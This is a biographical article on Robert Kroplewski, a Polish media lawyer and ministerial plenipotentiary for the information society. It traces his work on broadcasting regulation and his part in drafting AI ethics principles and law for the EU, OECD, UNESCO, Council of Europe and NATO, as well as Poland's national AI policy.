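# Robert Kroplewski: Polish lawyer and ministerial plenipotentiary for the information society

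## From media and telecommunications law to the ministry

Robert Kroplewski is a Polish lawyer who was the digital affairs minister's plenipotentiary for the information society from 2016 to 2024. While in that post, he also sat on expert groups that prepared AI principles and AI law for several international organisations. He came to AI fairly late. He had worked on broadcasting and telecommunications law for some two decades before 2016, and the title of his new post did not include AI.

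Most of what is known about those two decades comes from four short profiles. The fullest is the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Robert Kroplewski* (2019). Two others, with the same title, come from the OECD and the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel. The fourth is a page of the Instytut Sobieskiego (Sobieski Institute), a Warsaw think tank that has counted him among its experts on media and new technologies since 2006. The ministry's and Bruegel's profiles have almost the same wording and probably share a source, so a date that appears in both is only weakly confirmed.

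### Training and private practice

Kroplewski is a legal counsel (*radca prawny*), which is one of Poland's two main regulated professions for practising lawyers, alongside advocate. Unlike advocates, legal counsels may work as employees, so the in-house lawyers of Polish companies and public bodies are usually legal counsels. Kroplewski spent much of his career in this kind of in-house work.

He studied law at the University of Gdańsk. According to the Instytut Sobieskiego, he also attended a two-year seminar there in commercial law and private international law. He then took two postgraduate courses at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, one at its Institute of Intellectual Property and the other in competition, industrial property (patents, trade marks and designs) and computer law. None of the profiles gives dates for these studies.

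All but the Sobieski page date the start of his practice to 1994, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs calls him a "convergence practitioner" from that year. Convergence is the merging of broadcasting, telecommunications and computing. The media scholar Jędrzejewski, in *Media publiczne w świecie konwergencji*, describes it as a change in how people collect, store, process and distribute content once all of it is digital. This was a problem for lawyers because each industry had its own rules. Broadcasters needed a licence and were responsible for what they aired, while telephone companies were responsible for their networks and prices but not for what callers said. A film delivered to a household over a telephone line fits neither set of rules well. Poland's Broadcasting Act dated only from December 1992, so lawyers entering the field in 1994 were working with very new law.

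In 2000 he opened his own firm, Kroplewski.com. He also became an arbitrator at two private courts, one belonging to the Polish Chamber of Commerce and the other to the Polish Chamber of Information Technology and Telecommunications. These courts settle business disputes when both parties agree to use them. According to the legal directory Chambers, the second chamber has a court for internet domain disputes, but the profiles do not specify what kind of case he heard.

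### The National Broadcasting Council, 2004 to 2006

His first senior public post was director of the legal department at the National Broadcasting Council (Krajowa Rada Radiofonii i Telewizji, or KRRiT). The constitution requires the Council to protect freedom of speech, the right to information and the public interest in broadcasting. It awards radio and television licences, supervises programmes and advertising, and deals with the licence fee that helps fund public media.

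One of the cases from his time there concerned Radio Maryja, a Catholic station classed as a "social broadcaster". Polish law gives that status to non-commercial stations, which carry no advertising and in return get their licences free. In February 2005 Lech Wałęsa, the former president, complained to the Council about a discussion programme on the station. The Council's staff analysed the law and the recording. The Council criticised how the programme had presented its material, but concluded that the case did not meet the statutory conditions for opening proceedings to revoke the station's status (KRRiT, 2005).

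A regulator that chooses among applicants partly by who owns them needs some protection against someone buying the winner afterwards. On 1 September 2005 the Council adopted standard licence wording for this purpose, set out in KRRiT's *Stanowisko Krajowej Rady Radiofonii i Telewizji w sprawie formuły zapisów właścicielskich* (2005). Each licence would name the company's shareholders, and the company would have to report every change in its shareholding to the Council's chair. If anyone else came to hold at least 50 per cent of the capital or of the votes, that would count as a takeover of control.

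Late that year, deputies of Law and Justice (PiS), which had won the autumn election, introduced a bill to restructure the Council. In its *Stanowisko z 30 listopada 2005 roku Krajowej Rady Radiofonii i Telewizji* (2005), the Council examined the bill's constitutional basis, division of powers and drafting, and objected that it altered a media order which constitutional norms had shaped over 15 years. Parliament nevertheless passed an act on 29 December that cut the Council from nine members to five and changed its powers and how its chair took office. Poland's ombudsman challenged the act as unconstitutional, arguing among other things that it privileged social broadcasters over other stations and that parliament had adopted all of it in breach of the constitution's article on urgent bills (Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich, 2005).

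The Council faced these legal questions while Kroplewski ran its legal department, and his staff probably worked on them. However, the Council issued the papers in its own name, so his personal role in them is inferred from his job title. He left in 2006, the year after the act.

### Expert for the regulator, the ministry and the Sejm, 2006 to 2011

For the next five years, according to profiles from the Ministry of Digital Affairs and Bruegel, he advised the president of the Office of Electronic Communications (UKE), which regulates telecommunications and manages radio frequencies; the Ministry of Culture and National Heritage, which prepared media legislation; and the culture and media committee of the Sejm, the lower house of parliament. The profiles list no opinion, report or article that he signed in this period. The work of the three bodies is well documented, and most of it involved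 convergence.

The culture ministry had until the end of 2009 to bring into Polish law a European directive that extended television rules to audiovisual media services generally, including video on demand. Newspapers had reason to worry because video on their websites might fall under broadcasting law. The press publishers' chamber, Izba Wydawców Prasy (2009), responded to the ministry's consultation that August with a letter that began by describing the condition of the press.

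Funding was also disputed. An act of May 2009 would have replaced the licence fee with "programme licences". According to the Senat's *Opinia do ustawy o zadaniach publicznych w dziedzinie usług medialnych* (2009), each licence would have listed the public tasks a broadcaster took on and the sum it could expect for them from a central fund. The president vetoed the act, and discussion moved to a successor bill. In a debate published by the Fundacja Batorego (Batory Foundation), one speaker recalled a proposal to finance the fund from value added tax on advertising, at roughly 700 to 900 million złoty a year.

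The large task at the telecommunications regulator was the move from analogue to digital terrestrial television. A digital transmitter sends out a "multiplex", a bundle of several channels on one frequency. In Poland, one body reserved the frequency and another chose the channels. According to the regulator's account in Kancelaria Sejmu's *Pełny zapis przebiegu posiedzenia Komisji Kultury i Środków Przekazu* (2012), the transcript of a Sejm committee meeting, the UKE and the Council began the process in 2009 and reached an impasse, mainly over which company would operate the network. The government adopted a plan in June 2010, and parliament passed a switchover act on 30 June 2011.

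The same transcript shows how awkward the split was. In 2011 the Council gave four places on the first multiplex to new broadcasters. The UKE's president doubted that this was good for pluralism and competition, because two of the four companies belonged to one capital group. But the law gave the UKE a say only over the technical parameters, which its president approved on 13 July 2011. By April 2012 more than two million people had signed a protest against the Council's decision to leave out the Catholic channel TV Trwam. Kroplewski was by then one of the few Polish lawyers who had both worked on the Council's side and advised the UKE.

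### Telewizja Polska, to 2016

He then headed the legal office of Telewizja Polska (TVP), the state-owned public broadcaster. The Ministry of Digital Affairs and Bruegel say he started in 2011, while the Instytut Sobieskiego says 2012, and none cites a TVP document. A start around the turn of the year would explain both dates, but this is a guess. All three say he left in 2016.

TVP was short of money when he arrived. The Senat's *79. posiedzenie Komisji Kultury i Środków Przekazu* (2011) records how its acting president, Bogusław Piwowar, described the company's finances to senators in February 2011. In 2009 TVP had made the first loss in its history, more than 200 million złoty. The licence fee had recently brought in 30 to 35 per cent of its income, but it supplied only 13 per cent in 2010, and Piwowar expected about 10 per cent in 2011. That came to 144 million złoty, while the regional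 branches alone cost 366 million. The company was offering staff payments to leave voluntarily, asking the Council to change the licence of one of its thematic channels, and paying for the rights to the 2012 European football championship.

A broadcaster's legal office normally handles work of that kind (employment terms, licences, copyright and sports rights). It also deals with statutory deadlines, and the switchover act had set several. TVP's main channels had places on the first multiplex only until April 2014, after which the company was to rely on the third. At the end of March 2012 the third multiplex reached 58 per cent of the population. Under the timetable then in force, the first analogue transmitters were to close that November and the last in July 2013.

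Kroplewski's departure coincided with a change of leadership at TVP. On 30 December 2015 the new PiS majority changed how the heads of public media are appointed, and on 8 January 2016 Jacek Kurski replaced Janusz Daszczyński as TVP's president, as Film New Europe's *New President of Polish Pubcaster TVP Appointed* (2016) reported. The profiles give neither the month Kroplewski left nor a reason.

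### The 2016 appointment

"Information society" is a policy term for a society whose economy, administration and communication depend on digital information and networks. It also appears in Polish statute. The Dziennik Ustaw's *Ustawa z dnia 22 grudnia 2015 r* (2015), an act that redrew government portfolios, placed the development of the information society and the fight against digital exclusion under *informatyzacja*, a field that belongs to the digital affairs minister. The act also placed Poland's international obligations in computing and telecommunications in that field, along with its part in shaping EU policy on computerisation.

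The minister at the time was Anna Streżyńska, who held the post from 16 November 2015 to 9 January 2018, according to MDWiki's *Anna Streżyńska*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. She had spent much of her career in telecommunications and competition policy, and was president of the UKE from 2006 until early 2012. Kroplewski had therefore already advised her as regulator when she made him her plenipotentiary. She may well have chosen him because she knew his work, though no published statement of her reasons has been found.

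A ministerial plenipotentiary is someone a minister appoints to act for the minister in a named field, and is not a member of the government. Streżyńska's ministry created Kroplewski's office by ordinance no. 6 of 3 March 2016. The Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Zarządzenie nr 35 Ministra Cyfryzacji z dnia 29 października 2025 r* (2025), which repealed that ordinance, gives its date and title. The repeal is based on article 34(1) of the Act on the Council of Ministers, which deals with a minister's direction of subordinate offices, and the founding ordinance was very probably based on the same provision. The founding ordinance's title indicates that it listed the plenipotentiary's tasks, but neither the repealing act nor the profiles describe them.

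Kroplewski's actual mandate remains unconfirmed. The closest available model is a similar post for IT projects, which Streżyńska set up six months later in the Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Zarządzenie nr 34 Ministra Cyfryzacji z dnia 7 września 2016 r* (2016). The minister appoints and dismisses that plenipotentiary, who answers directly to the minister and relies on the minister's office for support. The plenipotentiary coordinates the ministry's own units, advises its leadership, helps with policies and strategies, and represents the minister at meetings. The coordinating duties were specific to IT projects, but advice and representation would suit an information-society brief just as well and are roughly what Kroplewski went on to do.

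In 2016 the Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's strategic programme, *Kierunki Działań Strategicznych Ministra Cyfryzacji*, called for a strategy for building the information society and for efficient coordination of that work. The ministry's companion paper on Europe, *Kierunki Działań Europejskich Ministra Cyfryzacji*, started from an estimate that about 75 per cent of law now originated in the EU and described Poland as too weakly represented there, including on expert and advisory bodies. The ministry led for Poland on the reform of EU telecommunications law, where it expected to negotiate over the convergence of technology and content and over fair terms between telephone companies and competing internet services. It also led on online platforms, electronic privacy and the free flow of data. These subjects were familiar to a lawyer with Kroplewski's background, and AI was not yet among the headings.

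The title is easy to confuse with that of government plenipotentiary (*pełnomocnik rządu*), a more important office that the Council of Ministers creates by regulation under article 10 of the same act. In April 2016, *Rozporządzenie Rady Ministrów z dnia 26 kwietnia 2016 r* (2016) created one for the computerisation of the courts. In March 2017, *Rozporządzenie Rady Ministrów z dnia 14 marca 2017 r* (2017) created another for the EU's digital single market. Both posts went to secretaries of state, the rank just below minister. The 2017 regulation obliges other government bodies to cooperate with the plenipotentiary and hand over information. The plenipotentiary may set up expert teams and bring draft documents before the Council of Ministers, and must report to it every year.

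A minister's ordinance cannot bind other ministries in that way. Kroplewski was also one of several plenipotentiaries in the ministry. An undated Ministry of Digital Affairs list of the *Minister's plenipotentiaries*, from mid-2020 at the earliest, includes him alongside colleagues responsible for open data, local government and data centres. From March 2017, a secretary of state in the same ministry held the government-level mandate for the digital single market, the subject closest to Kroplewski's brief.

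## Drafting international AI ethics and law, 2018 to 2024

In June 2018, two years into his post at the ministry, Kroplewski joined the first of five international bodies that were working on principles or rules for AI. He represented Poland at the OECD and the Council of Europe, while UNESCO appointed him as an independent expert, although he was still a ministerial plenipotentiary. Because all five bodies wrote collectively, his membership shows only that he had a chance to influence their texts. Crediting him with a particular provision would require minutes or a signed contribution, and none has been found so far.

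### The European Commission's expert group

In March 2018 the European Commission invited applications for a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG). The call planned for up to 30 members: individuals sitting in a personal capacity, individuals representing an interest shared by several stakeholders, and organisations such as companies, research centres and trade unions. The Commission could also bring in public bodies. It received nearly 500 applications and appointed 52 experts, according to *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018).

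Kroplewski's OECD profile lists him in the group from that June, and Instytut Sobieskiego lists him there until 2020. Neither specifies whether he sat as a public official or applied as a lawyer in his own right.

The group had no powers of its own. EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* lists it as informal and temporary. Under the European Commission's *Rules of Procedure of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, it acted at the request of DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department, which also ran its secretariat and could replace anyone who missed two meetings in a row. The earlier call for applications stated that the group's papers would not bind the Commission to any specific follow-up.

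Smuha's *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the Commission wanted two papers: ethics guidelines, and recommendations on policy and investment. A draft of the guidelines came out in December 2018 and drew more than 500 comments, and the final version followed in April 2019. ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines* summarises the three components of its central idea, "trustworthy AI". The AI must be lawful, meaning that it complies with all applicable laws. It must be ethical, which can require more than the law does. It must also be robust, both technically and in its social setting, because a well-meant system can still do harm when it fails.

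The guidelines then name four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and seven more practical requirements. Altiorem's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* lists the seven, which mean roughly the following:

- **Human agency and oversight:** people can make informed choices about a system and can step in when it goes wrong.
- **Technical robustness and safety:** the system is accurate, withstands attack and has a fallback if it fails.
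- **Privacy and data governance:** its operators protect personal data and control the quality of the data they use.
- **Transparency:** they can trace and explain its decisions, and people know that they are dealing with AI.
- **Non-discrimination and fairness:** it avoids unfair bias, and people of different ages and abilities can use it.
- **Environmental and societal wellbeing:** its developers consider effects beyond the individual user.
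- **Accountability:** someone answers for the results, and people who suffer harm can seek redress.

An accompanying assessment list helps developers check whether a system meets each requirement. The policy and investment paper followed in June 2019, with 33 recommendations to EU institutions and national governments on subjects such as skills, data, research funding and regulation.

Neither paper is binding. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, lists the guidelines' seven requirements in its preamble as non-binding principles. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, which companies must follow, overlap with some of these requirements, including human oversight, transparency and data governance. The guidelines themselves are still voluntary in 2026.

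A serious objection to the group's membership is that companies had a large share of the seats on a body that was writing ethical standards for their own products. According to the European Commission (2022), the final group had 50 members: 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from government agencies or public authorities. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, gave these figures in a written answer to the European Parliament.

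Breton defended the group's membership by saying that the two papers covered research, deployment, data protection, business and law as well as ethics, so the Commission needed companies of different types and sizes from different sectors. He added that people who applied in a personal capacity had declared their interests and that the Commission had scrutinised the declarations. The papers' scope explains why the group included a range of companies, but it is a less convincing reason for giving industry almost four times as many seats as civil society. The declarations also did not apply to members who openly represented a company. Industry was the largest bloc in the group, although this does not show that it changed the wording.

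### The OECD's expert group and the later working party

In November 2018, according to his OECD profile, Kroplewski also joined the OECD's expert group on AI, known as AIGO. The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the group's job was to propose AI principles that their governments could accept.

Kroplewski's capacity is clear from the OECD's list of participants, where he is the only member for Poland, although the list misstates his title as representative of a "Minister for Digitalisation of the Information Society". The group had 55 members: 31 from national delegations, two from the European Commission, nine from recognised business, trade union, civil society and technical bodies, and 13 invited experts. Companies had a much smaller share of the membership than in AI HLEG. Four members came through the OECD's business committee, and a handful of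 the invited experts worked for firms such as DeepMind and OpenAI.

Two subgroups worked on what AI is and on the life cycle of an AI system. Their listed co-moderators came from Mexico, Slovenia, the United States and the French research institute INRIA, and did not include Kroplewski.

The group's proposal became the basis of the OECD AI Principles, which the organisation adopted in May 2019. OECD's *About AIGO* lists five principles for AI itself, which should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent and explainable, be robust, secure and safe, and have someone accountable for it. Five further recommendations are that governments invest in research, provide data and infrastructure, adapt regulation and allow for testing, prepare workers, and cooperate internationally. The principles overlap considerably with the EU guidelines issued a month earlier.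 Kroplewski sat on both groups, but the European Commission also had two officials in the OECD group, so his membership is not needed to explain the resemblance.

The Principles are a recommendation, so governments that accept them make a political commitment, not a legal one. They were revised in 2024 and are still in use in 2026. Their definition of an AI system is the part most widely adopted elsewhere. According to the European Commission's *Wniosek Decyzja Rady w sprawie zawarcia, w imieniu Unii Europejskiej, Konwencji ramowej* (2025), a proposal for the EU to join the Council of Europe's AI treaty, both that treaty and the AI Act base their definitions on the OECD's, updated in November 2023.

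Instytut Sobieskiego adds that Kroplewski was vice-chair of AIGO in 2022 and 2023. The expert group of that name had finished long before then. OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024) describes two later bodies. ONE AI, a broader network of experts, first met in early 2020. The Working Party on Artificial Intelligence Governance, also abbreviated AIGO, dates from early 2022, when the OECD's digital policy committee gave official status to the informal group that had been working on national AI policies. Member governments nominate the Working Party's delegates, and its main job is to help those governments put the Principles into practice.

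If Kroplewski was vice-chair, it was of this working party, three years after the Principles. The claim is plausible but unconfirmed. He was already a government member of ONE AI, and the working party has a bureau, the usual term for a chair and vice-chairs. But the OECD's description of the working party does not name the bureau's members, and the text of his OECD profile stops in 2020.

### UNESCO's recommendation

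The best evidence that Kroplewski did some of the drafting himself comes from UNESCO. In November 2019 its General Conference of member states asked for a recommendation on the ethics of AI within two years. UNESCO (2020) reported that its director-general, Audrey Azoulay, had appointed 24 independent experts in March 2020 to write the first draft as the Ad Hoc Expert Group (AHEG). Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI* gives their term as 24 months. Kroplewski's OECD profile dates his appointment to February 2020, which may be when he was invited.

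Because the pandemic kept the group from meeting in person, its members worked online in working groups for six weeks from the end of March. Six of them coordinated this work: Kroplewski, Yi Zeng, Peter-Paul Verbeek, Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, Golestan (Sally) Radwan and Julie Owono Assevini. This account comes from a copy of UNESCO's *Ethics of artificial intelligence* on the website of an academic media conference. The original page on UNESCO's site has not been found, but the copy's account of the drafting agrees with UNESCO's other documents. The copy does not specify which working group each of the six looked after. Ruttkamp-Bloem chaired the AHEG, and Radwan and Verbeek were vice-chairs. Kroplewski held neither position.

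The first version was ready in May 2020, and a consultation followed. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports more than 800 responses to an online survey, more than 500 participants in regional meetings and about 500 in workshops run by partner organisations. Together they produced more than 50,000 comments. The experts had about three weeks from mid-August to review the feedback, including a week of online meetings that more than 100 observers registered to follow. They finished their draft on 7 September.

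That draft deliberately avoids a single definition of AI, because any definition would have to change with the technology. It covers the whole life of a system, from research to disassembly, and gives particular attention to UNESCO's own fields of education, science, culture and communication. It also gives more attention to inequality between countries than the EU and OECD texts do, and its preamble states that low- and middle-income countries have had too small a part in the debate on AI ethics. The preamble also refers to AI HLEG's guidelines, the OECD expert group and the Council of Europe's committee. Kroplewski belonged to all three bodies, but the drafters would probably have known about them without him.

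Governments then sent written comments until the end of 2020, and the director-general used these to prepare a new version. A special committee of government experts negotiated the text in April and June 2021. UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) records around 300 participants from 102 member states, and observers including the United States, which was not then a member. The General Conference adopted the Recommendation on 24 November 2021.

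Any sentence that Kroplewski's working group wrote in April 2020 would therefore have had to survive revision by the experts and the director-general, and negotiation by governments. His coordinating role shows that he took part at an early, formative stage, but it shows little about his influence on the final text.

The Recommendation calls for member states to take whatever legislative or other steps they need to put its principles into effect, but it does not oblige them to. States do not ratify it, so it has no list of parties, and in 2026 it remains as adopted. Kroplewski continued to speak about it in Poland. *UNESCO and the Ethics of AI* (2023), the Polish National Commission for UNESCO's programme for an online seminar that June, lists him as a panellist under his ministerial title.

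### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. Its work on AI led to the Framework Convention, a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty is the only one of these texts that can legally bind states.

Two committees prepared the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI. In September 2019 the organisation's Committee of Ministers set up the first, the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), to examine whether a legal framework was feasible. Stoyanova (2025) writes in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that CAHAI's study of December 2020 put forward a framework convention as one option. Such a treaty lays down broad principles and leaves states considerable freedom in applying them. The study gave three reasons in its favour: detailed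 rules for AI might be premature, more states would be willing to join, and rigid regulation might hold back innovation. The second committee, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), then negotiated the treaty.

Kroplewski's profiles give different dates for when he joined CAHAI. The OECD profile says he became a member in October 2019, a month after it was created, while the Instytut Sobieskiego profile gives 2020 to 2024 for the two committees together. He could have been nominated in autumn 2019 and started work the next year, but neither profile cites a CAHAI document.

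The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2024) for CAI's ninth plenary, in Strasbourg from 23 to 26 January 2024, confirms that he sat on the committee as plenipotentiary of the Polish minister. He was Poland's only delegate. France and Germany sent two people each and the United Kingdom sent 19, while six member states sent no one. This was the second-to-last plenary before the committee finished the text in March. A delegate covering every article alone would have had to choose carefully where to intervene.

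What he said there is hard to establish. Stoyanova found that the public documents from CAI's ten plenaries contain nothing about the positions of individual states, and that the drafting sessions were confidential. The European Commission also negotiated for the EU as a whole, which probably left delegates from individual EU countries less room to take their own positions.

The treaty applies to AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Its parties must adopt laws or other measures, which can be stricter where harm is more likely or more severe. According to the Commission's 2025 proposal, these measures must protect human dignity, equality, privacy and transparency, among other things. Parties must provide for repeated risk assessments, effective remedies for people whose rights AI has violated, and notice to people that they are dealing with a machine.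 They must also consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium, and each must have at least one effective body to oversee compliance.

The treaty has large exceptions. It does not cover national defence. National security activities are also exempt, but they must still respect international human rights law. Research on systems not yet available for use is mostly exempt too.

The regulation of private companies was the most contentious point. The treaty's duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a state must address the risks but may choose between applying the treaty's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures". Stoyanova compared the published drafts with CAHAI's study and concluded that negotiators had lowered protection, partly by regulating companies only indirectly. However, she thinks the treaty lacks fixed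 risk categories like those in the AI Act because it is more abstract, and that this need not make its obligations less robust.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy* records that, in declarations made so far, Norway and the EU have chosen to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, the EU through the AI Act and its other laws. Ukraine has opted for other measures.

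The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Albania signed most recently, in June (Council of Europe, 2026). Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards those three.

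Poland has not signed the treaty that Kroplewski helped negotiate. No other EU country has signed separately either, and the EU intends to implement the treaty through its own law, so the missing signature is weak evidence of Poland's attitude to the text.

A new committee on emerging digital technologies, CDNET, has since replaced CAI. The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) on CDNET's first session, in April, describes the committee as the treaty's custodian and records an appeal for the treaty's early entry into force. The committee is also developing HUDERIA, a method for governments and organisations to assess the risks an AI system poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

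### NATO's review board

The fifth body, NATO's Data and AI Review Board, dealt with defence, which the Council of Europe had to leave out. Instytut Sobieskiego lists Kroplewski as a member from 2022 to 2024 and describes the board's task as developing standards for AI and data in the alliance. In October 2022, NATO's defence ministers agreed to set up the board. Its first assignment was to develop a certification standard that developers and armed forces could use to check a system against the principles for responsible use in NATO's 2021 AI strategy. These include lawfulness, human accountability and the ability to switch a system off if it behaves in unintended ways.

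Kroplewski's seat and any part he had in a standard are unconfirmed. The institute cites no NATO document and does not say who appointed him or what he worked on. The dates do fit, and the government had already sent him to Strasbourg and Paris, so it could well have nominated him here too.

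## Polish AI policy and the end of his office

Kroplewski's best-documented work in government is a draft proposal for Poland's first national AI policy, which he and an official from another ministry presented in August 2019, two months after the EU expert group finished its second paper. The proposal's editorial credits list the two men as heads of the drafting team. The evidence of his role in the stages before and after that draft is much weaker.

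### From the 2018 assumptions to the 2019 draft

The work started from *Założenia do strategii sztucznej inteligencji w Polsce* ("Assumptions for an AI strategy in Poland"), which independent experts wrote in 2018 in voluntary working groups at the digital affairs ministry. Kroplewski had been a plenipotentiary in that ministry for two years, so he may well have dealt with the groups, but no known document connects him with their text.

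On 26 February 2019, the four ministers responsible for digital affairs, for entrepreneurship and technology, for science and higher education, and for investment and development signed a memorandum that set up a joint team to turn this material into a policy. Kroplewski and Jan Filip Staniłko, who ran the innovation department at the entrepreneurship ministry, led the twelve-person team. It produced *Polityka Rozwoju Sztucznej Inteligencji w Polsce na lata 2019–2027* (2019), by Ciesielski, Flakiewicz and colleagues, which the government put out for public consultation on 20 August. The draft does not attribute particular chapters to anyone.

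In its subtitle, "autonomy" meant that people should stay aware and in control when they deal with machines, and "competition" meant fair conditions on a market where large platforms use AI. Both reflected the team's worry about dependence. The team feared that AI would transfer wealth created in Poland to whichever countries or multinational organisations were best at building and controlling it. They wanted Poland to train and keep more specialists, own more intellectual property and take a new approach to the data that Polish society and business generate. They also expected AI to remove a very large number of routine jobs and create many well-paid creative ones.

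By 2025 Poland was to have more than 700 firms building AI and to join the top 20 to 25 per cent of countries that build it. The team called these targets ambitious but in keeping with the country's economic potential. That is hard to reconcile with their own estimate that Polish AI builders would have to grow almost 25-fold by then.

To get there, the draft sets out nine conditions for a working AI "ecosystem": organisation, skills, data, funding, infrastructure, technical standards, ethics, law and international cooperation. The chapter on organisation divides the work among existing and planned bodies. The Council of Ministers' digital affairs committee is at the top, above bodies that include a virtual research institute, a virtual chair of ethics and law, an observatory for AI's effects on the labour market and another for international AI policy.

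### What the draft took from the EU and the OECD

The draft's clearest borrowing is its definition of AI, which a footnote credits to the EU's AI HLEG and the OECD's AIGO, the two groups on which Kroplewski sat. It defines an AI system as software, alone or built into a device, that perceives its surroundings through data, draws conclusions from what it knows and decides on the best action to reach a given goal. The system may also adjust its behaviour after analysing the effects of its earlier actions. According to the contents list by Ciesielski and colleagues, an annex titled "Consensus on the definition of AI" sets out the two groups' versions.

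The team wanted Poland to support the EU's effort to become the world leader in "trustworthy AI". They also presented this as an economic opportunity that could help Poland avoid the middle-income trap, in which a country's growth stalls before it becomes rich.

The third is an opening note on the documents the policy takes into account, including AI HLEG's ethics guidelines, its policy and investment recommendations, and the OECD's recommendations. The note also mentions further texts expected from the Council of Europe and UNESCO, where Kroplewski would soon also be working. The ethics annex partly addresses application, with headings for an ethics guide, a pilot ethics test for AI systems, certification and ways of building ethical principles into a system's design.

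Kroplewski was the obvious person to bring these ideas from Brussels and Paris to Warsaw, but Polish officials had reason to use them even without him, since the texts were public by August 2019 and Poland was a member of both organisations. The emphasis on national sovereignty and fair competition, and the plan to market Polish AI under the brand "+PL", look more like the team's own contribution.

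### An early critic

In *Uwagi do strategicznego programu sztucznej inteligencji w Polsce*, Włodzisław Duch, who works on machine learning and the brain at Nicolaus Copernicus University in Toruń, gave a blunter account of where Poland stood. The paper is undated, but it mentions an event of October 2018 in the past tense and seems to belong to the early discussion of a strategy. It addresses no specific draft, so it is not a response to the August 2019 text.

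Duch's main complaint was a shortage of trained people. Only a few places in Poland did doctoral-level research in AI, while the United Kingdom was planning 1,000 AI doctorates by 2025. Companies were hiring away the staff who should have been teaching. To recruit a postdoctoral researcher, he wrote, a Polish university had to offer at least as much as a doctoral student's stipend in Germany. Poland also had no competence centre that could work on AI problems in medicine or language for the state, and no long-term national programmes, least of all for high-risk research. He thought the state had invested far more in hardware than in people. He feared that it would now pay for simple applications built by people who had never taken a course in AI, which might produce a few small successes but still leave Poland behind.

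He asked for a cross-ministry government programme, a network of a few internationally recognised centres, doctoral schools, and a permanent expert body to oversee the strategy. Much of the paper presents projects from his own laboratory, which would have benefited from such spending, but that does not invalidate his points about pay and doctoral numbers.

The 2019 draft partly addressed Duch's points. It came from several ministries, had a chapter on funding for basic research and included programmes to train AI teachers. It is unclear whether the ministry ever answered Duch directly or replied to the people who took part in the 2019 consultation.

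### The 2020 policy and its results

The government released the final version in January 2021 as the "Policy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in Poland from 2020". According to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, a country note based on a 2024 survey and interviews, the policy covers six areas: society, innovative companies, science, education, international cooperation and the public sector. For each area, it sets goals for 2023, 2027 and later years, and names the responsible ministries and cooperating bodies.

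A governance centre at the prime minister's chancellery, chaired by the digital affairs ministry and the Council of Ministers' digital affairs committee, was to coordinate this work. It would consist of a policy task force, a scientific council, a legal task force for changing regulations, and observatories for the labour market and international AI policy. Both observatories had already appeared in the draft that Kroplewski co-led.

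The evidence for his role in the final text is a speaker profile for an OECD event, which calls him "steward and co-author" of the policy. Speakers usually supply such profiles themselves. Co-authorship is plausible because he had led the draft. "Steward" could mean anything from coordinating the ministries to presenting the result at conferences, and no known source shows which changes he made or resisted in the roughly sixteen months between the draft and the final text.

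The policy had no overall budget. It named the main public programmes for innovation and the AI projects they could also finance, so Duch's worry about long-term money was still fair. The OECD describes the policy as a way to direct and monitor measures across government. The note lists many of these, including an AI centre of excellence (about EUR 4.6 million), the Polish language model PLLuM (EUR 3.4 million) and university courses for AI specialists. Most business support was for technology in general, with AI as one permitted use. Poland did best on open government data, where it ranked second in the EU.

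This is an inventory of activity and spending, compiled partly from officials' reports, and it does not show how much would have happened without the policy. The ministry's own later draft policy gives a less favourable picture of business use, citing Eurostat data for 2024 in which 5.9 per cent of Polish firms with at least ten employees used AI, compared with 13.5 per cent across the EU, and only Romania had a lower share.

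The ministry's Working Group on AI (GRAI), founded in 2020 to support the policy, brings together 350 experts in 14 subgroups, according to *Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an entry in the OECD's policy database. In December 2024 the group proposed priorities for the next policy.

### NASK and the Future Industry Platform

During these years Kroplewski also held posts at two state institutions, both of which had a place in the 2019 draft. The first was NASK, a national research institute for computer networks and cybersecurity. Instytut Sobieskiego's profile of him lists him as deputy director of NASK's AI and data analytics centre, AIDA, in 2019 and 2020. The centre starts and coordinates AI projects for public administration, cybersecurity, education and the media, and aims to become a leading centre for Central Europe. No NASK document confirming his post has been found.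 The profile gives no months, so it is unclear whether he held the post while he was leading the draft.

From 2020 he worked for the Future Industry Platform (Platforma Przemysłu Przyszłości), a state foundation that helps manufacturers adopt digital technology. Sources differ on his title there. The Sobieski profile lists him as "expert and manager" of the foundation's digital platform, while the OECD speaker profile lists him as its "CEO". Uniwersytet w Białymstoku's *Biogram*, a form for a 2022 conference at the University of Białystok, lists him as director of the foundation's strategy and development department.

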